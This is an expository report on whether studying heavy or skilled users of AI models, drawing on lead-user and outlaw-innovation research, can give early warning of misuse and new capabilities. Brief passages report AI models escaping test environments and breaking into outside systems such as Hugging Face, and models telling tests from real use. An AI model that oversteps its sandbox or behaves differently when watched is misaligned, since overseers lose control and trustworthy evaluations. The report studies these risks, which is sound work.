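# Studying Power Users of Frontier AI Models to Anticipate Misuse and Unexpected Capabilities

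## What power users are and why they might give early warning

A power user of an AI model uses it much more heavily, or with much more technical skill, than most users do. A developer tests a new model for some weeks and releases it. Millions of people then use it for months in ways the developer did not plan, and some of them find abilities that the tests missed or new ways to do harm. If a small, recognisable group tends to make these discoveries first, a developer, regulator or outside researcher who watches that group might learn of them early enough to act.

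Short tests can mislead designers of ordinary products too. Krolczyk (1997), who worked on interface design at Xerox, pointed out that usability studies last hours while people may use the product for years, so success in a study often reflects how familiar the product feels at first. For AI models, the time for testing is shrinking. Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some outside evaluators get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run. Yet the time they need is probably growing. annawang (2026) argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, for instance when many copies work together, when a task runs long or when the model keeps a memory.

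A release reveals behaviour that testing missed partly because so many people use the model. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while ten million conversations with the public will produce it about ten times. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million a week in January 2026. Volume is a reason to watch all users, but the case for watching power users in particular also depends on some people being so much better at finding such behaviour that a few thousand of them reveal what would otherwise take a crowd.

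Some harm also occurs before a model has any users to study. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the most important barrier. Studying power users cannot help with this kind of failure because it covers what people do with models once they have them.

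### Models, agents and misuse

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts to a model such as GPT-5. The distinction matters because the same model can do more in one system than in another.

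An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little instruction in between. An agent asked to speed up a slow website may read the code, run a test, change a file and run the test again before a person looks at anything. The software around the model, called a scaffold, makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anyone who can program can write a scaffold, so users can extend what a model does without retraining it.

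Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour that it has but does not show by default. A better-worded request is sometimes enough, but elicitation can also take a purpose-built scaffold and a good deal of trial and error. OpenAI, writing about third-party evaluations, separates elicitation, which concerns whether a model can plausibly produce a capability at all, from the question of whether the model's safeguards hold. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those safeguards, so that the model gives answers its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues note that simple jailbreaks, such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, still sometimes work.

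Misuse means using a model to cause harm or to break the law or the provider's rules. This is broader than what Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, which requires an intent to harm. Someone who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity may break the provider's rules without hurting anyone, but others can then use the same method to cause harm.

### Why makers lack a full list of what a model can do

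Developers of AI models write the training procedure, and the model learns from examples how to do tasks. Developers can test for any ability they think of, but unlike the engineers who design a dishwasher, they have no specification that lists everything their product can do. Bengio and colleagues state that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use of a model that may encounter a very large range of situations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes of AI systems surprising the people who work with them, attributes the frequent surprises from language models to the scale and breadth of their training data.

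Arithmetic is an early and much-cited example of an unexpected capability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Over the same range, the general measure of how well models predict text improved smoothly, so a developer who followed only that measure would have had no particular reason to expect the jump in arithmetic.

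The jump may have been less sudden than it looks. The last increase in model size was more than thirteenfold and the one before it about twofold, so a steep rise is less strange than it appears from the three scores alone. The scoring also gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit sum right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *q*³. Accuracies of 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit would then produce scores of roughly 1, 8 and 80 per cent. The survey reports that improvement generally looked smooth when researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a graded measure. This objection matters less to someone trying to anticipate what people will do with a model, because use can change abruptly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Many people will use a calculator that is right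 80 times in 100, but few would rely on one that is right 8 times.

Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues describe as an "evaluation gap." Tests often overstate a model's abilities because real tasks are messier than benchmark questions. They could also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. People who use a model for their own purposes provide evidence of both errors. They find out which advertised abilities fail on real work, and they occasionally discover abilities that no test had covered.

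### Heavy use and technical skill

"Power user" can mean someone who uses a model for many hours or someone who uses it with skill, and writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two. A man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is well placed to run into failures that appear only in long use. A security researcher who opens the same model twice a month, but connects it each time to tools she has written herself, is better placed to find abilities that have to be elicited.

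OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* ranks subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus plan by how much reasoning they get the model to do. It defines the power user as the subscriber at the 95th percentile and the typical user as the one at the median, and finds that the power user gets seven times as much reasoning from the model. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. The measure excludes customers on the more expensive Pro plan and programmers who reach the models through their own software, who are probably the most skilled users. It also doesn't distinguish hard problems from badly posed ones, so someone who submits the same muddled question a hundred times will rank high.

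OpenAI writes that power users apply AI more comprehensively as well as more often, and so produce more valuable work. That may be true on average, but measuring how much reasoning they use does not establish it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly criticizes the company for treating heavy use of reasoning as productivity, and adds that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. Skill has to be measured differently. *Metrics for the In Situ Detection of Software Expertise*, which studies conventional software, includes among its dimensions whether a person's way of working suits the task, how good the result is and how well the person knows the subject. A provider's count of messages or tokens does not directly measure any of these.

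### Lead users

The case for expecting some users to be ahead of the rest comes from marketing research. In *Lead Users*, the management scholar Eric von Hippel (1986) pointed out that companies ask customers what they will want, but most customers in fast-changing fields lack the experience to answer. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) supported this point with older experiments on problem solving. In one, 81 per cent of the people who had learned a complicated method for measuring out water with jars kept using it where a simple one would do, compared with nobody in the control group. In another, people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers were much less likely to think of bending it into a hook.

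He proposed asking lead users instead. A lead user is someone who faces a need before most users do and expects to benefit greatly from meeting it. Each condition has its own justification.

Being ahead matters because new technologies and tastes take years to spread through a society, so at any moment some people already live under conditions that others will reach later. Von Hippel thinks lead users' imaginations are as bound to the familiar as anyone else's, but what is familiar to them is still in the future for other people. His example is a manufacturer that badly needs a process improvement today that many others will need in two years.

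The expected benefit matters because it makes people act. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) derives this condition from studies of industrial invention, which found that firms invest more in getting a solution when they expect to gain more from it. A user who is ahead of a trend but only mildly inconvenienced will put up with the inconvenience and build nothing that an observer could find. If the user has a strong need but is not ahead of a trend, they may build something ingenious that nobody else will ever want.

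Neither condition depends on hours of use, and some evidence suggests that hours are a poor substitute. Von Hippel reports a survey by Franke and Shah of 197 members of four sports communities, among them glider pilots and canyoning enthusiasts. Those who had built or modified equipment practised their sport on 72 days a year and the others on 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The innovators had belonged to their communities longer and spent more days a year with other members (43 against 33). This is a single survey of hobbyists, based on self-reports, but it gives a reason to doubt that the accounts with the most use on an AI service are the ones to watch.

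The theory is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, von Hippel says that a researcher must name a trend before looking for the people who lead it, because nobody is a lead user in general. In his first study, the trend was toward fitting more circuitry onto a board. For AI, a researcher could pick the growing length of the tasks that people hand to agents, but studying the leaders on that trend might reveal a good deal about office work and nothing about voice-cloning fraud. For capabilities that nobody expects, there is no trend to name in advance. Second, the theory forecasts needs, while early warning about AI also requires knowing what models can do. A pressing need can lead someone to discover a capability by trying until the model delivers, but a hobbyist can also elicit something remarkable that no one has a use for.

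von Hippel also limits the method's reach. In slow-moving trades such as steel and cars, he thinks typical customers can judge new products well enough. AI is about as far from that as a product can be, which makes the theory worth trying on it.

### Earliness, generality and visibility

The hope that power users can give early warning rests on three claims: that they reach a practice or capability before others do (earliness), that what they do spreads later (generality), and that an observer can see it in time to act (visibility).

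An invented example shows how they can differ. Members of a programmers' forum build an agent that writes false refund claims to online shops, with fake photographs of broken goods. An analyst at a retail chain reads the forum.

Suppose that ordinary shoppers had begun doing the same thing in the same month, using only a chat window. The practice would still have spread, and the analyst would still have seen the posts in good time, but the forum would not have been ahead of ordinary shoppers. She could have learned as much from a random sample of the shop's own refund claims.

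Now suppose the forum is months ahead and completely open, but the agent breaks every few days and only an expert can repair it, so nobody outside the forum uses it. The chain has then tightened its refund rules and annoyed honest customers over a fraud that a dozen people committed and that never spread.

In another possible case, the forum's members are the first to commit the fraud and it later spreads widely, but they run a downloadable model on their own computers and share the agent in a private chat. No provider has logs of what they do, so the analyst learns of the fraud only when the losses show up in the accounts.

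A useful warning needs all three claims to hold. If each held independently for seven practices in ten, all three would hold for about one in three, but the claims are unlikely to be independent. A highly skilled user may find a capability early, and the same skill may make that user a poor guide to less skilled people, at least until someone packages the method so that others can copy it. With misuse, the profit that gives others a strong reason to copy a fraud also gives those who discover it a strong reason to keep it secret.

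Two of the claims are part of von Hippel's definition of a lead user as someone who has needs that will become general and has them early. Researchers can therefore be certain who was a lead user only after the need has spread, and until then they have only indicators. The definition does not require lead users to be visible to researchers. Visibility was hardly a problem in von Hippel's setting because engineers were willing to answer a questionnaire about their circuit boards, but people who misuse AI models are less willing to disclose what they do.

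A provider can read the logs of its own service, while outsiders depend on what users publish and what the company discloses. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that much of the information needed to understand the capabilities and risks of frontier models is unavailable outside the laboratories that produce it. He gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, which nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified.

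The lead time, *L*, is the time between the first sign of a practice among early users and its wide spread. If an observer takes *d* to notice the practice and *r* to respond, the warning is fully useful only when *d* + *r* is less than *L*. If the shops need two months to notice a fraud and three to change their systems, they have a month to spare when the fraud takes six months to spread. If it spreads in four months, it is widespread a month before they finish, however early it appeared on the forum.

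Evidence for one claim is often used to support another. OpenAI's sevenfold gap compares people at a single moment, so it shows that some subscribers use far more reasoning than others, but not whether the rest will ever do what they do. To test earliness and generality, researchers have to record what the early group is doing, wait, and then check what everyone else took up.

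## How well lead users have predicted demand for other products

Few researchers on lead users have tested whether an observer could pick out in advance which inventions would spread. Most asked people at a single point in time what they had built, and then asked others whether they liked it. Their results give good reason to think that lead users innovate more than other people and that the wider market often wants what they make. There is much less evidence that predictions about which inventions would spread would have been accurate.

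### Who modifies products

The best-known study concerns software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic products. Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, drew names at random from the membership list of an engineering association and the customer list of a large supplier. They contacted about 178 people who qualified, and 136 filled in a questionnaire. The questions covered how dense the firm's boards were, how satisfied the respondent was with commercial software, when the firm had started using such software, how innovative it considered itself, and whether it had built its own.

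Twenty-three per cent of customers had built their own, and one firm had put more than 25 person-years into it. Suppliers had told the researchers that few customers would do this because of the cost and expertise involved.

Urban and von Hippel then used cluster analysis, a procedure that sorts respondents into groups whose answers resemble each other. They identified one group of 38 as lead users, of whom 87 per cent had built their own system, against 1 per cent of the other 98. That contrast is partly built in. Whether a firm had built its own system was one of the answers that went into the sorting, and it counted for far more than any other: its weight in the equation that best separated the two groups was 0.94, and the next largest was 0.27. The procedure had more or less divided the builders from everyone else, so a huge gap in building was bound to appear. (In his 2005 review, von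 Hippel describes the 87 per cent as having developed or modified their software, which is broader than the original question.)

The other differences between the groups are more informative. The lead users' boards had an average of 7.1 layers, compared with 4.0 for the other group, and printed lines 11 thousandths of an inch wide, compared with 15. Their firms had also begun using design software about seven years earlier. The sorting into groups also used these answers, but gave them so little weight that the gaps are probably real. Firms that built their own software were further along the trend toward dense boards.

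Studies in other fields have found the same link. In Franke and Shah's survey of sports communities, 32 per cent of respondents had developed or modified equipment, ranging from 18 per cent of the snowboarders to 41 per cent of the glider pilots. (The 37.8 per cent in von Hippel's summary table is the survey's response rate.) The innovators rated themselves higher on both lead-user conditions. Here too the measures overlap with the outcome, because one of the statements used to measure being ahead of the trend was about having developed new techniques. Morrison, Roberts and von Hippel guarded against this problem better in their study of 102 Australian libraries. They asked libraries to name others that were ahead, and these outside judgements did not differ significantly from the libraries' ratings of themselves. Libraries that had modified their catalogue software scored significantly higher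 on being ahead.

The share of users who innovate varies widely with the group surveyed. It was 22 per cent among surgeons at German university clinics and about 10 per cent among people who received mail-order catalogues for outdoor goods. Von Hippel warns that these figures are probably too high for users in general, since people who have invented something are more likely to answer a questionnaire about inventions.

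### Whether other people wanted the results

To find out whether ordinary users wanted what lead users wanted, Urban and von Hippel asked a group of experts from five lead-user firms near MIT, including Bell Labs and Raytheon, to specify the best design system that current technology allowed. To exclude unrealistic ideas, they accepted only features that at least one of the five firms already used. They then sent the people who had answered the earlier survey short descriptions of three systems: the group's concept, the best commercial product, and a system for laying out curved boards.

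About 60 people replied. Asked to choose among these systems and the one they already used, 79 per cent chose the group's concept and 5 per cent chose the best commercial product. At a price of $150,000, respondents put their chance of buying at an average of 52 per cent for the concept and 20 per cent for the commercial product. They still preferred the concept when it was priced at twice as much as the commercial product.

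This is encouraging, but the comparison was uneven because the concept existed only as a page of text, and nobody had to pay for it or make it work. A list of good features from five excellent engineers might well beat an existing product whether or not the engineers were lead users. Testing the concept against one from a group of ordinary users would settle this, but Urban and von Hippel acknowledge that they did not run that comparison. They assumed, based on earlier experiments on problem solving, that lead users would do better.

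The curved-board system was also the work of a lead user, who had designed it to fit circuits into odd spaces such as the inside of a telephone handset. Only 6.5 per cent of respondents ranked it first. The researchers had expected this and included the system to check that respondents were not simply approving of anything new. The result shows that they were not, and that a user can be far ahead in solving a real problem that few others have.

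When lead users love a product and other users do not, Urban and von Hippel write, the others may come to want it once their needs catch up, or they may never want it. They suggest that the lead users' preference is more likely to spread if both groups care about the same qualities in a product, or if ordinary users like the product more the more expert they are. It is less likely to spread if only one section of the lead users is enthusiastic. In Urban and von Hippel's own data, the two groups gave similar weight to the same qualities, with no statistically significant difference. But with 17 lead users and 43 others, the test could easily have missed a difference that mattered.

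In the sports communities, manufacturers were already selling 23 per cent of the reported innovations or soon would be. Lüthje surveyed 262 German surgeons and found that the share was 48 per cent for innovations by lead users. Both figures combine products already on the market with products expected to reach it. Among users of the Apache web server, Franke and von Hippel found that innovations were more commercially attractive the more strongly their inventors fitted the definition of a lead user. This is better evidence than a simple count because it relates how far ahead users were to how attractive their innovations were.

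### The forecasts at 3M

The largest commercial claim for the method comes from a study at the manufacturer 3M. *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared five funded ideas from lead-user projects with 42 funded ideas that the same 3M divisions had developed conventionally. The paper calls this a natural experiment because 3M had used both approaches for its own reasons. The average lead-user idea was projected to reach $146 million in annual sales after five years, about eight times the $18 million for a conventional idea.

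Both sums are 3M's sales forecasts, and the researchers describe the one for lead-user ideas as conservative. The forecasts are some evidence, since people at 3M were deciding where to spend money. But they are a poor test of whether lead users predict demand, because they are themselves predictions of demand. An enthusiastic team may produce a better idea, a more optimistic forecast or both. There were also only five lead-user ideas, so one very large forecast could have raised the average a lot, and 3M had not assigned teams to the two methods at random.

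*Organisational adoption of the lead user method* (Hannukainen, Mäkinen and Hyysalo, 2017) followed two companies that did not continue with the method after a successful pilot, although both had intended to repeat it. Staff left, the work took more time and effort than expected, and those who knew how to run such a project found it hard to pass on the knowledge. A method that reliably multiplied sales by eight would have given the companies a strong reason to continue. Their stopping suggests that the benefits were not obvious enough to outweigh these ordinary difficulties, though it is not evidence that the lead users were wrong.

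### What manufacturers did not already know

A product idea can appeal to many people even if the manufacturer already knows about it. For early warning, novelty matters at least as much as appeal, and the Australian library study is unusual because it measured novelty.

The libraries used computerised catalogues bought from outside suppliers. Twenty-six per cent had changed the hardware or software well beyond the adjustments the supplier provided for. One added directions for finding books because its collection was spread confusingly over several buildings. Others added multilingual searching or let readers reserve books from the catalogue. The researchers described 39 of these changes to development managers at two catalogue manufacturers. The managers judged 25 of them to be of at least medium commercial importance, and the manufacturers eventually built many of the functions into their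 own products.

But the managers thought the changes had given their companies new information in only 10 to 20 per cent of cases, or about four to eight of the 39. The firms had usually already known about the need.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover the unexpected by watching advanced users, but it rests on the memory of two managers. People can easily believe they predicted a feature once it is familiar, so the managers may have underestimated how much was new at the time. Australian libraries had also adopted such catalogues about eight years after American libraries, and some of their ideas may have reached the manufacturers from abroad.

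Knowing of a need is also different from knowing that someone has met it. Von Hippel points out that a manufacturer may hear of a need early and wait years until serving it looks profitable. By contrast, a company worried about misuse may have a long list of things that people could do with its model. If it learned that somebody had done one of them, it would know which to deal with first.

The libraries' changes rarely duplicated one another, with one exception: nine libraries separately programmed internet search before their suppliers offered it. That repetition might have been a sign that the feature would spread. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence that repetition predicts what will spread, but a researcher could test the idea on AI users by recording how often unconnected people build the same thing.

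### The problem of hindsight

Urban and von Hippel cite earlier studies that started with successful products and traced each one to its inventor. Users had developed 82 per cent of the commercialised scientific instruments in the sample and 63 per cent of the equipment used to make semiconductors and electronic assemblies.

These studies leave out user inventions that failed. Suppose users invented 82 of 100 successful instruments. Someone who predicted that every user-built instrument would succeed would have been right half the time if users had built 164 in all, but only once in a hundred times if they had built 8,200. Users' share of the successes would be 82 per cent in both cases.

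Recall is the share of real developments that a forecaster warned of, and precision is the share of warnings that came true. The 82 per cent is an upper limit on recall, because even someone who watched every innovating user could not have foreseen the instruments that manufacturers invented themselves. It does not measure precision. The sports and surgery studies come closer to measuring precision because they start from what users built. They probably overstate it, because people are more likely to remember and report an invention that a manufacturer took up than one that they abandoned.

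The choice of trend can also introduce hindsight. Before looking for lead users, Urban and von Hippel had talked to expert engineers and seen historical data showing that board density had been rising for years. They chose a sensible trend that the industry already knew about. Their study therefore shows that lead users can supply good solutions to a recognised problem, but not that watching them would have revealed a problem nobody had recognised.

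The literature may understate the value of lead users. Von Hippel notes that the samples probably did not include the most advanced users in the world, so a better search might have found better ideas. However, the researchers in these studies never recorded predictions of which user practices would become common, and by what date, and then checked them. Without such a record, a reader cannot tell how many wrong forecasts the same method would have produced.

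In *The roles of product lead-users and product experts in new product evaluation*, Ozer (2009) tracked the accuracy of new product evaluations over time. Ozer found that lead users and product experts differ in accuracy, and that companies can make their evaluations significantly more accurate. Accuracy over time is the right thing to measure, although judging a finished proposal is easier than noticing an unnamed practice among thousands.

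### Lead users compared with other groups

Lead users are useful for early warning only if they predict better than the people a company would otherwise ask. One alternative group is "emergent-nature consumers", marketing researchers' term for people who can both imagine how a new idea might be used and analyse it critically. They can do this for any product, even without special experience of the field.

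*“Typical” Consumers Need Not Apply*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes the study behind this idea, by Praveen Kopalle, Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak. They gave personality questions to more than 1,000 adults from an online panel and sorted them into four groups. Participants then used an online bulletin board to make a product more appealing after a company had abandoned it following a trial with typical consumers. Finally, participants rated six resulting concepts on 15 attributes. The concept from the group that scored highest on emergent nature got significantly better ratings than the other five.

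Hoffman's team also concluded that emergent-nature consumers were better than lead users at developing concepts. *Comparing Lead Users to Emergent-nature Consumers as Sources of Innovation* (Hamdi-Kidar, Keinz and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from two studies. In the first, an online competition, participants developed ideas for services together and a crowd of consumers judged them. In the main study, participants submitted product ideas individually and industry experts judged them. Lead users produced the most commercially promising concepts in both, ahead of emergent-nature consumers and average users.

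Two results with different judges are more convincing than one, and this comparison with average users is missing from the circuit-board study. But lead users and emergent-nature consumers may not be very distinct. Vernette and Hamdi-Kidar, in *Lead-Users vs. Emergent Nature Consumers for Marketing Co-Creation*, found that the emergent-nature trait makes a person more likely to be a lead user in a particular field. They regard the trait as the characteristics of a lead user extended to all products. This would help explain why selecting for one can work nearly as well as selecting for the other. The general trait is somewhat appealing for an AI developer with no particular trend to follow.

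Comparisons between lead users and experts are harder to use as evidence about predicting demand. *Clockspeed effectiveness of lead users and product experts* uses a survey of 421 European manufacturers and finds that working with either group is associated with faster product development, with a larger effect for lead users. However, development speed doesn't show whether lead users correctly predicted what other customers would want.

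A company also has to keep looking for new lead users. *Industrial product development with lead users as a source of Schumpeterian opportunity* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and colleagues, 2024) studied 139 small high-tech firms. The more closely a firm's customers fitted the lead-user definition, the more the firm pursued radical products, ones that could upset the practices of a whole industry. This link was stronger with new customers than with long-standing business partners. If AI users are similar, a developer that keeps consulting the same trusted testers will hear fewer surprises from them over time. However, the study measured how radical the firms' plans were, not whether they succeeded.

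### Users who work against the maker

All the users described so far wanted something that a manufacturer would gladly sell them. *Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, 2006) introduced the term "outlaw innovation" for changes that users make to a product against the maker's wishes or the law. The paper applies the term to people who alter devices, build systems for sharing copyrighted files, or break into other people's computers.

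For *Tapping Into the Underground* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005), the management scholar Ethan Mollick studied such users in software, telecoms, video games and DVDs. He followed their message boards, read their document archives and interviewed innovators, company employees and outside analysts. He found that underground groups typically consist of "elites", who understand the system and make it do things its makers never intended, and "kiddies", who use the elites' tools, often without knowing how they work. Mollick thinks companies can do little to keep determined users out of a product that interests them, and should plan on being breached.

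Flowers opens with the example of Aibo, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999 with a limited set of actions. An owner who became known as AiboPet began publishing software that extended them, including a program that made the dog dance. In 2001 Sony sent him letters demanding that he remove files from his website. He closed the disputed parts, other owners protested, and Sony withdrew its objections. Sony published technical specifications and a development kit in 2002. In 2004, about three years after AiboPet, it released free tools very similar to his, with a motion editor for composing dance routines.

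File sharing spread faster. Napster, the first major service for swapping music over the internet, opened in the autumn of 1999 and peaked at 26.4 million users in February 2001. A court order led to its closure that July. Record companies saw what was happening but couldn't respond before the practice spread. Their lawsuits even brought Napster publicity and new users. By the time Napster closed, programmers had already released Gnutella, which had no central server for a court to shut down. Apple opened its legal music store in April 2003 and had sold more than a billion downloads by February 2006.

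Flowers concludes that the people who built file-sharing systems fit the definition of lead users almost exactly, and he calls outlaw users in general a kind of "pariah lead user" who reveal trends that established firms would rather resist. He is less sure about some of the people who alter products, because they may simply enjoy breaking a manufacturer's restrictions, and then their work need not indicate wider demand. He meant his cases as illustrations and chose them because the outlaws' work had consequences, so we can't tell from them how many clever hacks interested nobody. The same problem arises with the scientific instruments.

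### What Xbox owners did with the tools

Data on the two classes of outlaw user come from a survey of people who modified the first Xbox, the game console Microsoft launched in 2001. The console cost $299 in the United States and was in effect a cheap, powerful computer locked to run only software Microsoft had approved. Users had broken the lock by the end of that year. For *Outlaw Community Innovations*, Schulz and Wagner (2008) put an anonymous questionnaire on two websites for people who modified the console and received 2,256 responses in the spring of 2005. About 20 per cent of respondents had contributed to unauthorised software, and the rest only used it.

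Almost 95 per cent of respondents had installed the Xbox Media Center, a program written by volunteers that let the console play films and music, which Microsoft's own software did poorly. Far fewer had installed server software (15 per cent), an office suite (7 per cent) or a program for internet calls (6 per cent). The innovators used their consoles for such computer-like purposes more often than the adopters did. Someone who studied only the innovators would therefore have seen the one application that nearly everyone took up and several that few others wanted, and would have needed another way to tell them apart.

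The two groups also had somewhat different reasons for modifying their consoles. The fun of hacking was important to 78 per cent of innovators and 63 per cent of adopters, while 58 per cent of innovators and 66 per cent of adopters called running pirated games important. Respondents owned an average of about 53 games, but only 13 were original copies. Schulz and Wagner found no significant difference between the groups in their attitudes to copyright.

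In his study of four underground communities, Mollick had drawn a sharper contrast between innovators, who wanted to discover things, and adopters, who were more often vandals. In the Xbox survey, the gap on piracy is only eight percentage points, and a majority of the innovators also wanted pirated games. Still, the gap suggests that people who ask a tool's inventors what it is for will tend to underestimate how much harm others will do with it.

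The survey is limited evidence of how practices spread. The adopters had joined specialist websites, and more than three quarters of all respondents had soldered a chip into their console, so they were not typical Xbox owners. The researchers also questioned everyone at about the same time, more than three years after users had broken the lock. They could show what had become common among enthusiasts, but not which group had started each practice or how long it took to reach the rest.

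### From wanted to unwanted uses

The main finding that carries over from ordinary products to unwanted ones is that people with a strong need to change a product and the skill to do so tend to innovate before others. A manufacturer's disapproval does not reliably stop them, but the threat of legal trouble has some effect. Among the German surgeons, those who worried about liability were significantly less likely to have invented anything. Rules against misuse therefore probably discourage the more cautious innovators and leave those who are less worried about consequences or better at hiding.

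Other people come to share a lead user's needs over months or years, but outlaw tools can spread much sooner because many people already have the need and lack only the skill. Plenty of people wanted free music before 1999, for example. Flowers observes that the internet lets a few gifted individuals share their work with many users, so a small group can have an outsized effect. For AI misuse, the moment to watch for may therefore be when somebody packages a difficult method so that anyone can run it.

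People nobody was watching may also adopt a technique. Flowers describes how Sony BMG, a record company, put copy protection software on millions of music CDs. The software hid itself on the buyer's computer and was extremely difficult to remove, much like the software intruders use to conceal a break-in. Hackers later exploited the weakness it created. An analyst who expected the technique to pass from skilled intruders to less skilled ones would have missed its adoption by a large corporation.

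Figures such as 23 and 48 per cent do not transfer to misuse, because they count what manufacturers chose to sell, and no manufacturer decides whether a method of fraud reaches the market. Its spread depends on how much it earns, how easily others can copy it and how quickly its targets defend themselves. Defence also makes forecasts harder to judge. If a company learns of a fraud early and blocks it, the fraud never becomes common and the warning looks mistaken, whereas a manufacturer that acts on a lead user's idea helps the prediction come true.

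Outlaw users are also harder to reach than circuit-board engineers, and they often hide their identities from the product's maker. Researchers have still learned a good deal about them, because many enjoy discussing their work and more than 2,000 Xbox owners answered questions about piracy in an anonymous survey. People running a profitable fraud are less forthcoming, so the outlaw innovators researchers know best are probably among the less harmful.

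## How to find lead users among millions of accounts

Lead users are rare. *Mountaineering* (Mäkinen, Helminen and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Lüthje, who questioned 2,043 people and found 22 lead users, or 1.1 per cent. Some search methods produce names, and others produce a list of things people have built or done. Such a list may be enough for a warning, but researchers need to know who the people are to follow what they do next.

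### Questionnaires

Screening means finding rare people by testing everyone in a sample, usually with a questionnaire. The researcher contacts a list of people, asks them a set of questions, and scores each person who replies. Because ordinary users reply too, the researcher can see how far lead users differ from the rest. The cost grows with the length of the list, and the accuracy of the scores depends on how well people judge themselves.

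Researchers have disagreed about what to ask. In *Measuring Lead Userness*, Paulus, Jordanow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 articles and found that 23 of them measured lead-user status as a single quality, although von Hippel's definition has two conditions. They built a new scale of 30 statements about smartphones, each rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Fifteen statements concern being ahead of the trend: having ideas before others do, learning early about coming products, and having modified products before similar features went on sale. The other fifteen concern expected benefit: problems with existing products, needs that no product meets, and the gains a person expects from a solution. They began with 60 statements in six groups and dropped seven that expert judges did not sort consistently. From each group, they then kept the five statements that correlated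 best with the rest of the group.

To compare the scale with seven older ones, they gave all eight to 196 members of a consumer panel, along with questions about past innovation and plans to innovate. They report effect sizes as *f*², the extra share of variation that a measure explains divided by the share that remains unexplained. An *f*² of 0.35 is conventionally considered large. For past innovation, the new scale reached 1.80, while the older ones ranged from 0.43 to 1.59. For plans to innovate, it reached 1.34, while the older ones ranged from 0.57 to 0.85.

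When Paulus and colleagues put the new scale into one model with the measure that Hamdi-Kidar and colleagues had used, the two added almost the same amount on past innovation (0.27 for the new scale and 0.26 for the older one). On future innovation, the new scale added 0.46 and the older one 0.01. But "future innovation" here means that people said in the same questionnaire that they intended to innovate, and nobody checked whether they did. Some of the scale's statements also resemble the outcome, since a person who reports having modified a phone before anyone else will naturally report having improved one. The scale clearly agrees with what people say about themselves, but it is still unknown how well it would predict what they do.

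Another test relied less on self-description. About 300 people on a crowdworking site each proposed a concept for a smartphone, an e-bike or a refrigerator, and 300 other consumers stated what they would pay for some of these concepts. They said they would pay 22 to 32 per cent more for the highest scorers' concepts, for example €621 against €508 for a smartphone. However, each contest compared the highest scorers with the ten lowest, who averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 on the seven-point scale, while the average for all entrants was 3.0 to 3.4. People who disagree with nearly every statement about a product may not care about it. A comparison with average entrants would probably have shown a smaller gap.

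The questionnaire also has a six-item version, with one statement from each group. It explains 6 to 11 percentage points less of the variation in innovation and related behaviour, which seems acceptable if people would otherwise abandon the questionnaire halfway. An AI provider could use it as a quick first filter. Paulus and colleagues adapted the statements to e-bikes and refrigerators by changing the name of the product, and a provider could try the same with coding agents. It would have to repeat the survey periodically, because Paulus and colleagues regard lead-user status as temporary and dependent on a person's current needs.

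### Pyramiding

Pyramiding means finding rare people by asking each person to name someone who knows more than they do. The searcher calls a few people with a strong interest in the subject, then calls whoever they name, and continues until they reach people who have built something new. The method grew out of snowballing, which sociologists have used to reach hidden groups such as drug users and pickpockets by asking members to name other members.

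Referral chains can also lead out of the field. Von Hippel gives the example of antilock brakes, which engineers developed for aircraft because a landing plane must shed far more energy than a car. A car company that asked only drivers would not have heard of the technology. Mäkinen and colleagues report on an analysis of 1,147 interviews from eight lead-user projects, in which more than a third of the people who could recommend anyone useful pointed to a related field the searchers had not known about.

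Pyramiding, which follows referrals from person to person, can take much less work than screening a whole group. In *Pyramiding*, von Hippel, Franke and Prugl (2009) followed 663 referral chains in 18 settings. They also screened each group, so they could tell when a chain had reached the right person. On average, finding the person who knew most about a topic took interviews with 28.4 per cent of the group, and finding one of the top three took interviews with 15.9 per cent. Stockstrom, Goduscheit and colleagues (2016) also found pyramiding significantly more efficient than screening, in a sample of 942 children from 42 school classes. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same number of pupils, Stockstrom's group found that pyramiding took 31 per cent of the effort of screening. Pyramiding did better when other people could easily see the trait being sought, and its advantage grew with the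 size of the population.

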